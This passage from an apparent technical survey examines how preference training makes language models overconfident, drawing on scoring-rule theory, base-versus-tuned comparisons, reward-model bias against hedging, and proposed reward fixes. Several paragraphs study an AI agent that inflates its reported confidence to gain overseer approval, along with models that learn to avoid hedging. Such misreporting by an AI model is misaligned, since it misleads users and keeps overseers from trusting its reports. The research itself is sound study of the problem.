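The logarithmic score, the log of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. Pretraining maximises this score for each next token, which helps explain why base models tend to be calibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses it too, but there it rewards accurate forecasts of what the example's author wrote.

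The abstention rewards are close relatives of the Brier score. Scale the scheme with threshold $t$ so that a right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. A model that answers whenever $t$ is below its stated confidence $r$ then earns, over all thresholds between 0 and 1,

$$\int_0^r(1-t)\,dt=r-\frac{r^2}{2}\ \text{ if right},\qquad -\int_0^r t\,dt=-\frac{r^2}{2}\ \text{ if wrong}$$

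Doubling these amounts gives the Brier score, apart from a constant that does not depend on $r$. So a test that states a random threshold with each question, as Kalai and colleagues propose, gives a model the same incentive as asking it for a percentage and applying the Brier score. With one fixed threshold, the reward only encourages a model to be honest about whether its confidence is above or below that threshold.

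A preference reward is different because it depends on the text, not on the outcome. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, write such a reward as a function $h(r)$ of the stated confidence $r$. The function doesn't include the true probability $p$, so the same stated confidence scores best whether or not the model can answer the question. If raters like confident answers, the best $r$ on difficult questions is above $p$, and nothing in the objective limits how far above. Lovén and colleagues show that this applies to RLHF, DPO and several variants of DPO. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't correct the problem, because it measures distance from that model's outputs rather than from the truth, so at best it preserves whatever honesty the reference model already had.

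Raters who know the truth would not necessarily fix this if they only make plain comparisons. Suppose they compare "Finland, 95% sure" with "Finland, 60% sure", look up the result, and prefer the more confident version when Finland is right and the less confident one when it is wrong. If the model's answers to many such questions are right 60% of the time, the confident version wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones then learns a gap of $\ln 1.5$ in favour of "95% sure", and with $\beta=0.1$ the odds of the model saying "95% sure" rather than "60% sure" rise by a factor of about 58. The Brier score would have favoured "60% sure", but comparisons only count how often each version wins, so a confident error counts as a single loss however bad it is.

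An obvious response is to add a Brier term to the reward. It helps, but Lovén and colleagues prove that it can't fully restore honesty while anything else in the reward still depends on the stated confidence. They consider an AI agent that reports how confident it is before acting, while an overseer approves the action with probability $q(r)$. The agent's payoff is

$$V(r)=-w_C\,(r-p)^2+w_A\,q(r)\,R$$

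where $R$ is the reward for the task, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and on being allowed to act. If approval rises smoothly with $r$ and $w_A$ is small, the best report exceeds the truth by roughly

$$\frac{w_A R}{2w_C}\,q'(p)$$

where $q'(p)$ is how steeply approval rises at $p$. If the overseer approves everything above a fixed cut-off, the agent either reports honestly or jumps straight to the cut-off. With a true chance of 60% and a cut-off of 90%, the jump costs $0.09\,w_C$, so it pays as soon as $w_A R$ exceeds that.

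In RLHF with a Brier term, a reward model that favours confident wording corresponds to the overseer. The inflation of confidence is now bounded, and weighting calibration more heavily reduces it. Predicting how trained models behave from these incentives assumes that training comes close to maximising the payoff, which Lovén and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved for every kind of training.

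One proposed solution is to have one model choose the answer and a separate critic, trained only on the Brier score, report the confidence. The critic isn't rewarded for approval, so its training doesn't encourage it to exaggerate. However, it needs access to the answering model's uncertainty signal, and a good average score is weak evidence that the critic is safe to rely on. If its estimates are off by about 5 percentage points, its Brier score worsens by only about 0.0025, but many of the answers within a few points of the confidence cut-off can fall on the wrong side.

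## Comparisons of models before and after preference training

Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the models developers release are far less confident than theory predicts. Researchers measure how much confidence tuning adds in practice by asking a base model and its tuned version the same questions and comparing confidence with accuracy. In most of these comparisons, tuning makes models overconfident. The contribution of preferences is harder to determine because tuning also includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a chat format and often reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Researchers also disagree about whether a tuned model still has the information that separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

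### The first measurements

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant tuned with RLHF looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice tests, but that one correction repaired most of the damage. They set the model's temperature to 2.5. A temperature $T$ divides the raw score $z_i$ of each option before the model turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

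A temperature above 1 evens the probabilities out. With two options, $T=2.5$ turns a confidence of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. The more confident answer stays the more confident one, so the correction changes calibration and leaves the ranking alone. (With more than two options, the order of answers to different questions can shift a little.)

The exact solution of the RLHF objective shows when a single temperature is enough. Suppose the reward for an answer rises with the log of its probability under the reference model, $r=k\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Then

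$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+k/\beta}$$

and a temperature of $1+k/\beta$ restores the original probabilities. A temperature of 2.5 would correspond to $k=1.5\,\beta$. Rewards that depend on anything else, such as tone or topic, sharpen some answers more than others, and no single temperature can undo that.

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the model's confidence against its share of right answers on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A perfectly calibrated model's curve would follow the diagonal. The pretrained model's curve nearly did, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, while the version tuned with PPO had an ECE of 0.074. The plots compare only the start and end of post-training, so they don't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised fine-tuning before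 it. They also don't directly measure how well the model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The same year, *Just Ask for Calibration*, by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, tested asking tuned models to state their confidence. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, the stated percentages were usually better calibrated than confidence estimated from the model's probabilities, often with about half the ECE. So tuning can damage some measures of a model's uncertainty more than others.

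### Five base models and their tuned versions

The largest recent comparison, *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang and colleagues, September 2026), tested five base models and their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, and 9,758 from the quiz collection TriviaQA. Each model gave its single most likely continuation, and its confidence was measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Huang and colleagues counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. For example, one tuned model named Guillermo del Toro as the director of Star Wars with 99% confidence.

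The base models made 38 to 104 such errors and the tuned models made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493 as false.

Part of this increase occurs because tuned models give far more answers, both right and wrong, at 95% confidence or above. The middle columns below therefore show the share of these answers that were wrong, calculated from the paper's counts.

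| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Confident answers that are wrong, base | Same, tuned | ECE, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

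A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with at least 95% confidence. All five base models meet this standard, but none of the tuned models do. For someone who acts only on confident answers, the error rate would be three to ten times as high after tuning as before. This is a serious increase, though smaller than the headline multiples.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the paper's tables conflict. A breakdown by dataset gives Qwen3-8B 92 confident errors before tuning and 924 after, a tenfold rise instead of a 35-fold one. In the main table, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy falls from 55.3% to 45.6% with tuning, but in the breakdown it rises on both datasets. The accuracy conflict matters for the ECE, which goes up when accuracy falls even if confidence stays the same. The breakdown leaves out Mistral-Nemo-12B, but for the other four pairs, confident errors rise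 at least tenfold in both sets of figures.

### How much of it comes from preferences

Chat formatting is one alternative explanation, because tuned models normally receive a question wrapped in markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and base models don't. When Huang and colleagues removed the markers for three tuned models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. All three still made more confident errors than their base models, which made 63, 92 and 18 respectively.

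The paper attributes most of the overconfidence to the changed weights. Yet removing the chat format eliminated more than half of the confident errors in two of the three models. For LLaMA-3-8B, the new weights multiplied confident errors by six, and the chat format multiplied them by almost six again. The test was also not fully controlled, since the base models' prompt contained two solved examples and the prompt without the chat format had none.

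*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the format. Averaged over six pairs of models, tuning raised the ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat template added another 2.7. The two results are compatible because a count of answers above 95% confidence is much more sensitive to a small shift than an average gap is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user, which is one way the format could matter.

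Checkpoints saved between training stages allow a more direct comparison. The developers of Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, released the model after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Huang and colleagues tested all three versions. Entropy, in the last column, measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible first tokens of its answer.

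| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

DPO added the most errors, 363 of the 789. But SFT, which came before any training on preferences, caused the largest proportional rise in errors and about half of the fall in entropy. The last stage, whose rewards came from programs that check answers, added another 231 errors. So preferences are one of several contributors, and rewards tied to correctness don't prevent the problem.

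A second series of checkpoints, for the Zephyr model, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 with SFT, then rose to 655 with DPO. The drop after SFT is largely an effect of answer length. The SFT model answered in whole sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary words such as "the" lowered its average probability below the 95% cut-off. With a cut-off of 80%, it made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

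### A long DPO run and a capped one

To isolate the effect of DPO, Huang and colleagues trained the already tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct further on 3,000 preference pairs. One pass over the data changed little, with confident errors rising from 1,615 to 1,630. By the eighth pass, confident errors had risen to 2,409 and accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. After ten passes, confident errors were down to 2,137, but accuracy had fallen further to 42.9%, and the ECE had risen to 0.410 from 0.282 after the first pass.

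This fits the theorem that a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss. It is weak evidence about ordinary training, because ten passes over a small data set can cause overfitting, and the loss of accuracy suggests that the run damaged more than the model's confidence. A stronger penalty for leaving the reference model reduced confident errors slightly, as expected. After one pass, the model made 1,701 confident errors at $\beta=0.05$ and 1,595 at $\beta=0.2$, which is fewer than it made before training.

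The proposed remedy, a cap on the margin, mainly protects against the damage from training too long. After eight passes, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors, 35% fewer than standard DPO, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%. After one pass, it made only 39 fewer, a 2.4% reduction. The capped model's calibration still worsened, with ECE rising from 0.279 to 0.363 over the ten passes.

Qwen3-8B is the most informative exception. In the comparison of base and tuned versions, it had the steepest rise in confident errors, 35-fold according to the main table. But when Huang and colleagues trained it with DPO, its margin didn't grow uncontrollably, and the cap made almost no difference. Something other than runaway DPO margins must have made the released model so confident. One candidate is reinforcement learning, the last stage of its developers' post-training.

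### Three training methods on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, each with a different method. The data was 35,000 examples drawn from reading comprehension, news classification, common sense, maths and trivia, and training ran for 1,600 steps. The methods were SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method related to PPO that compares each sampled answer with the average of other answers to the same prompt. On classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. On maths and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

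| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but the averages only partly support this. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell under all three methods. The ranking got worse only under DPO and stayed about the same under GRPO. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence of how well each method repairs an overconfident model than of how each would change a calibrated one.

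How the DPO pairs were built also limits the result. The preferred answer was always the SFT target. The rejected answer was a random wrong label for classification and yes-or-no judgements, and an empty string for maths and trivia. In ordinary preference training, people usually compare two fluent replies and weigh tone, length and detail as well as accuracy. Pairs with an empty string teach a model that any answer is better than none, which is the opposite of what it would need to learn in order to abstain. They also contain no information about how doubtful the preferred answer is. None of the three runs used human preferences, so the experiment compares training objectives and does not measure the effects of human taste.

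SFT also trained the model directly on whether its answers were correct, an advantage that has little to do with imitation in general. Its data included right and wrong answers with the matching "Yes" or "No", and its loss is a proper scoring rule.

Within these limits, the results closely match the theory. The trivia answers were sorted into ten groups by confidence. After SFT, a group that was right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 46%, and one that was right 64% of the time had 64%. After GRPO, a group that was right 44% of the time had an average confidence of 1%, and one that was right 67% of the time had 96%. A model that earns one point for each correct verdict scores best by saying "No" when an answer's chance of being right is below 50% and "Yes" when it is above. DPO had a similar effect, and a group that was right 62% of the time had an average confidence of 100%. At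 the experiment's setting of $\beta=0.05$, a 60% preference for "Yes" would multiply its odds by $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300.

Extreme confidences make a system that relies on them hard to adjust. In one experiment, a model looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before further training, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

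On trivia, both GRPO and DPO improved the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.829 to 0.869 and 0.851 respectively. On maths, DPO lowered AUROC from 0.773 to 0.629. The rejected answers were empty strings for both trivia and maths, so they alone can't explain the difference.

### Rescaled or lost

A correction fitted on labelled answers can undo a rescaling of the model's confidence, but it can't restore a lost ranking of answers. The repair with a temperature of 2.5 suggests that preference training rescales confidence, but the same repair has not worked on every model.

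In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a single temperature to Llama-2-7b-Chat, which lowered its ECE on MMLU only from 0.298 to 0.270. They then trained one extra layer to predict a separate temperature for each token from the model's hidden state, and the ECE fell to 0.125. Tuning had evidently sharpened some predictions much more than others, and the activations contained information about which ones. The single temperature did poorly partly because it was fitted to general instruction data and not to the tests. But it worked well for the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, cutting the ECE from 0.150 to 0.065.

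A lower ECE after correction can also be misleading. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes a Llama model whose stated confidence needed a temperature of 17.6. This squeezed every prediction into the range from 44% to 56%, so the model reported roughly its average accuracy for every question. Its AUROC before the correction was 0.510, which means its stated confidence barely ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. The good stated confidence that Tian and colleagues found in the leading chatbots of 2023 therefore doesn't extend to every tuned model.

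*The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues for rescaling because RLHF compresses token entropy into a narrow range but preserves its ranking. Fitting a logistic curve cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.182 to 0.021. But the AUROC was only 0.599, and the corrected confidences had an average squared error of 0.247, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% for every answer. The tuned model's remaining signal on these questions was weak, and its AUROC can't by itself show that tuning preserved the ranking.

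The strongest evidence for loss comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and only 0.51 in tuned ones. When they drew ten new samples for each confident error, about 68% of the errors recurred unchanged, and semantic entropy can't detect errors this consistent.

However, the paper doesn't specify which answers the two AUROC figures cover. Its detailed tests of sampling agreement, which gave similar results of 0.535 and 0.516, include only answers with at least 95% confidence. Selecting answers this way removes most of the variation that the measure depends on. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 on models tuned for chat or instructions, so 0.51 can't be typical of tuned models.

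The counts for the five pairs allow a rough check on all answers, with each tuned model's answers split into those at 95% confidence or more and the rest. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the confident group contains 49% of the right answers and only 5% of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.72 if the split is treated as a two-level score. The other four tuned models have AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.77, so output probability still clearly separates right answers from wrong ones. The base models were too rarely above 95% for a fair comparison, so tuning may still have made the ranking worse.

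It did so to some extent even among the confident answers, where it reached 0.661 for Mistral-7B and 0.723 for Qwen3-8B. If a model gives one answer with a probability of 99.9%, ten samples all agree 99% of the time, and at 96% they still all agree two times in three, so sampling can't reliably detect differences this small. Theory predicts this pattern.

### What happens inside the model

Studies of activations mostly suggest that the information survives. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to tell true statements from false ones about, for example, which country a city is in. They then applied it unchanged to the tuned version. Across six datasets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a probe trained on the tuned model, and often slightly higher.

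The same study also looked for the cause of the extra confidence. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, act like a built-in temperature by scaling all the raw scores up or down together. If tuning worked only by changing this scaling, these neurons should have changed, but they were largely the same before and after, with similar properties. This fits the finding that one temperature often isn't enough.

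Huang and colleagues tested whether probes could tell if a model's own answer was right, which is harder than recognising a false statement. They trained the probes on 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones. Near the last layer, the AUROC was 0.809 before the long DPO run and 0.804 after ten passes, so the run that most damaged the model's outputs left the probe's performance almost unchanged. However, they also report a probe score for the capped model on the same number of examples, although that model made only 1,480 confident errors on the whole test. The scores therefore can't all describe each model's own answers, and the probes may have partly learned which questions are hard.

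In the experiments, the confidence arose in the last 15% of the layers, where the gap between the top two candidates for the first token suddenly widened. When Mistral-7B made a confident error on TriviaQA, which covers familiar facts, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 in the model's list of candidates. On PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, the median rank was 42. A probe may therefore reveal that an answer to an obscure question is wrong, but the right answer usually ranks too low to recover.

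Reinforcement learning with a badly designed reward can produce the same mismatch between a model's activations and its answers. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. The reward function gave a fixed amount for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. When that amount was too large, the models learned to give this answer almost every time. On the simpler puzzles, a probe fitted before the training could still predict the correct answer from the trained models' activations.

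Other work suggests that most of the change happens during SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B, another model with public checkpoints, recalled information from earlier in its prompt. The model failed 194 of 400 times before SFT, 58 times after it, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. A probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and then levelled off. Laubrock had checkpoints from every stage for two models, and in both, the change in how answers used information about a text's authorship also came during SFT. Both studies concern information in the prompt, so their results may not apply to facts a model learned in training.

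Current evidence suggests that preference tuning damages some of the five measures of uncertainty much more than others. It damages probes least. Output probabilities become unevenly inflated but can still be used to rank answers. Agreement between sampled answers becomes much less informative for the most confident answers, and the effect on stated confidence varies between models. A developer with access to the model's internals can therefore recover much of the information about uncertainty that a chat user can't.

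### Released systems

There is little public data on calibration for the systems people use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through technical reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration. The GPT-4 report had included it, but later releases did not.

Error and abstention rates are a partial substitute, provided the developer reports them separately. In a September 2025 post accompanying *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI did this for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

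| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But if a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, o4-mini scores −51 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Among the questions each model chose to answer, o4-mini was right 24% of the time and GPT-5-thinking-mini 46%, so the newer model was not simply abstaining at random.

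Figures like these can't show what preference training did, because the two models may differ in their pretraining data, SFT examples and rewards for correct answers, as well as in the preferences used to tune them. Outsiders have no base version to compare them with. Abstention rates also depend on the prompt and how the model responds to it. When Huang and colleagues told tuned models to say "I do not know" unless they were completely confident, Qwen3-8B dropped 75% of its confident errors and 35% of its confident right answers, while Mistral-7B-Instruct dropped only 8% and 3%.

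Public checkpoints such as those for Tülu 3 make it easier to isolate the cause of a change in confidence. But each training stage introduces new data as well as a new objective, so a jump in confidence after DPO could come from either. Separating the two effects would require several runs that start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts and human comparisons, changing only the objective.

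## Experiments on what raters and reward models reward

A reward model scores an answer from its text alone. If it penalizes hedges or low stated confidence, fine-tuning would therefore teach the language model to avoid them, no matter how well the language model's internal signals separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can test for such a penalty by changing only the confidence an answer expresses.

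### One answer, two confidence ratings

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran this test on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They began each prompt with an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones from 0 to 3. They then scored the answers with ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and with Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model tuned with DPO, whose log-ratios served as rewards.

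Without ratings, both models usually scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. When the chosen answer carried a low rating and the rejected answer a high one, the rejected answer scored higher much more often than it did without ratings. The other two comparisons each used two copies of the same answer, one rated high and one rated low. The copy with the high rating usually scored higher, whether the answer was a chosen or a rejected one.

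A higher score for a confident good answer is reasonable, so the evidence of bias comes from the rejected answers. But these answers were only worse than the alternatives, and some may have been correct. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction and tested a wider range of reward models, the bias was in the same direction but weaker.

### A penalty on hedging

This test compares high ratings only with low ones, so it can't show whether reward models favour confidence or penalise doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also included plain answers in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project 183 question-answer pairs about capital cities, phrased with 30 templates that language models commonly use. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's...") 0.82, and hedged ones ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") −1.86.

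The reward model scored emphatic answers well below plain ones, and hedged answers lower still. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged answers corresponds to raters preferring the plain version 99.7% of the time.

The penalty on hedging is enough to produce overconfidence, because people read plain statements as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked them to choose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. They relied on replies with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies with emphatic ones. When the reply opened with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

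A little algebra shows how much such a penalty matters. Let $R_1$ be the reward for a plain right answer, $R_2$ for a hedged right one, $R_3$ for a hedged wrong one and $R_4$ for a plain wrong one. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right gains from hedging when

$$(1-p)(R_3-R_4)>p\,(R_1-R_2)$$

If a wrong answer scores higher when it is hedged, so that $R_3>R_4$, hedging raises the expected reward once $p$ is low enough. But if hedged answers score lower even when they are wrong, the left side is negative and hedging doesn't raise the expected reward at any level of uncertainty, so no amount of training on that reward can teach a model to hedge when it is unsure.

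### What the raters contribute

Zhou and colleagues also searched four datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that human annotators are biased against uncertainty. The counts can't fully establish this, because hedged texts may have been worse in other respects and one of the four datasets is synthetic. The differences in the data are far smaller than the reward model's 99.7% preference, so the model seems to have amplified a slight tendency, at least on short questions about capitals.

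Confident wording also affects whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries. The models wrote some answers with hidden instructions to sound cautious, some with hidden instructions to sound authoritative, and some with neither. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the answers they thought contained factual errors. The three researchers then checked a subset themselves.

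| Instruction | Answers with factual errors, crowdworkers | Same, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every mark was justified, the crowdworkers missed 43% of the faulty answers in the cautious style, 79% in the normal style and 91% in the authoritative style. If an accepted answer earns one point and a rejected one loses one, guessing always beats abstaining once raters miss more than 50% of faulty answers, and the rates for the normal and authoritative styles are well above that. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, and the table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction.

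In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to rate overall quality from 1 to 5 and another to mark ten kinds of error, then estimated how much each error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. If a reward penalized errors in the same order, a wrong answer would score higher than declining to answer, and the policy with the highest reward would answer everything. The effect may be weaker for trivia, where "I don't know" is a more reasonable reply than it is to a request for a news summary.

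Answers that seemed more assertive also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. People may perceive good answers as more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings.

### Newer reward models

Developers of recent reward models curate their training data to remove known biases, such as a preference for long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the penalty on hedging persists in five reward models, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 ranking and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The paper compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions.

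On average, the reward models picked the right answer over a plain wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the right answer was hedged. The RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Llama-8B, picked a hedged right answer over a plain wrong one on only 26.5% of maths problems. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% to 10% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 27% to 39% for the OpenAssistant model. On this measure, the strongest reward model has the larger bias against hedging.

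One newer model, from the Allen Institute for AI, did better on one set of questions, favouring the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time. On maths problems, it did so 5.6% of the time.

Fein and colleagues then removed much of the penalty without retraining. They recorded each reward model's last-layer activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $\mathbf{p}$ of length one. From the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of any new answer, they subtracted the part along that direction:

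$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\alpha=1$, which removes that part, the average loss from hedging a right answer fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Skywork-Llama-8B picked the hedged right answer on 68% of maths problems, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The repaired models mostly gave higher scores to plain wording on questions they judged correctly and to hedged wording on those they got wrong, so the penalty had obscured some of the reward models' uncertainty.

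Reward models' scoring of stated confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers and checked whether a reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could judge correctly. The correlation between this preference and correct judgement was 0.35 for the best unmodified model. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the relevant directions at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but removing them at one and a half times that strength lowered it to 0.01. Two other models did best at half strength, so the strength must be tuned for each reward model, which requires labelled answers.

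Some developers use a general language model as the judge instead. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five such judges the reference answers, so they didn't have to know the facts. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded plainly, 90.1% when they were emphatic and 47.8% when they were hedged. Hedging lowered the rate for the larger Llama-3-70B only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on whether the content was correct. This suggests that people penalise hedging less when they can see whether an answer is right.

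### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two ways to stop PPO from rewarding high confidence on bad answers. Neither needs labels showing which answers are true.

The first, PPO-M, retrains an existing reward model. Each preference pair becomes four answers: the chosen answer with a high and a low confidence rating, and the rejected answer with a high and a low one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{M}}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(y_w^{+})-r_\phi(y_w^{-})\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(y_l^{-})-r_\phi(y_l^{+})\bigr)\bigr]$$

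where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and plus and minus mark the high and low ratings (the prompt is left out for brevity). The first term teaches the reward model to score the chosen answer higher when it carries the high rating, and the second does the reverse for the rejected answer. The ratings are still random numbers from 7 to 10 and from 0 to 3, and every comparison sets a high one against a low one. Nothing teaches the reward model when a 7 would be better than a 10.

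The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. It removes the confidence rating from the answer, scores what remains, and then adjusts the score:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $w=2$, as in the main experiments, and an average of 0.4, two answers would earn:

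| Score without the rating | Reward at 0.9 confidence | Reward at 0.2 confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.48 | 0.64 |
| −0.2 | −0.68 | 0.16 |

For the better answer, the adjustment at 0.9 confidence is $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$. Confidence now increases the reward for an above-average answer and reduces it for a below-average one.

The rule still isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model thinks its answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1.0 and a 40% chance of scoring −0.2. The expected score is 0.52, which is above the average of 0.4, so every increase in $s$ raises the expected reward and the best rating is 10 out of 10. If the chance of scoring 1.0 is below 50%, the best rating is 0. Because the adjustment is linear in $s$, a rating in between is never better than both extremes, whereas under the Brier score the best rating would be 60%.

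Comparing scores with a running average is another weakness, because Bradley-Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt and does not determine how scores for different prompts relate. A bad answer to one prompt may score above the average and a good answer to another below it.

### Lower ratings, similar ranking

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with six question sets covering maths, science, common sense, counting, common misconceptions and professional knowledge. They trained on 20,480 prompts, and for PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-exchange prompts asked for a confidence rating. The table gives simple averages across the six question sets for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first.

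| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.426 | 0.551 | 51.5% |
| PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 54.1% |
| PPO, some prompts asking for ratings | 0.459 | 0.506 | 53.8% |
| PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 54.4% |
| PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 53.6% |

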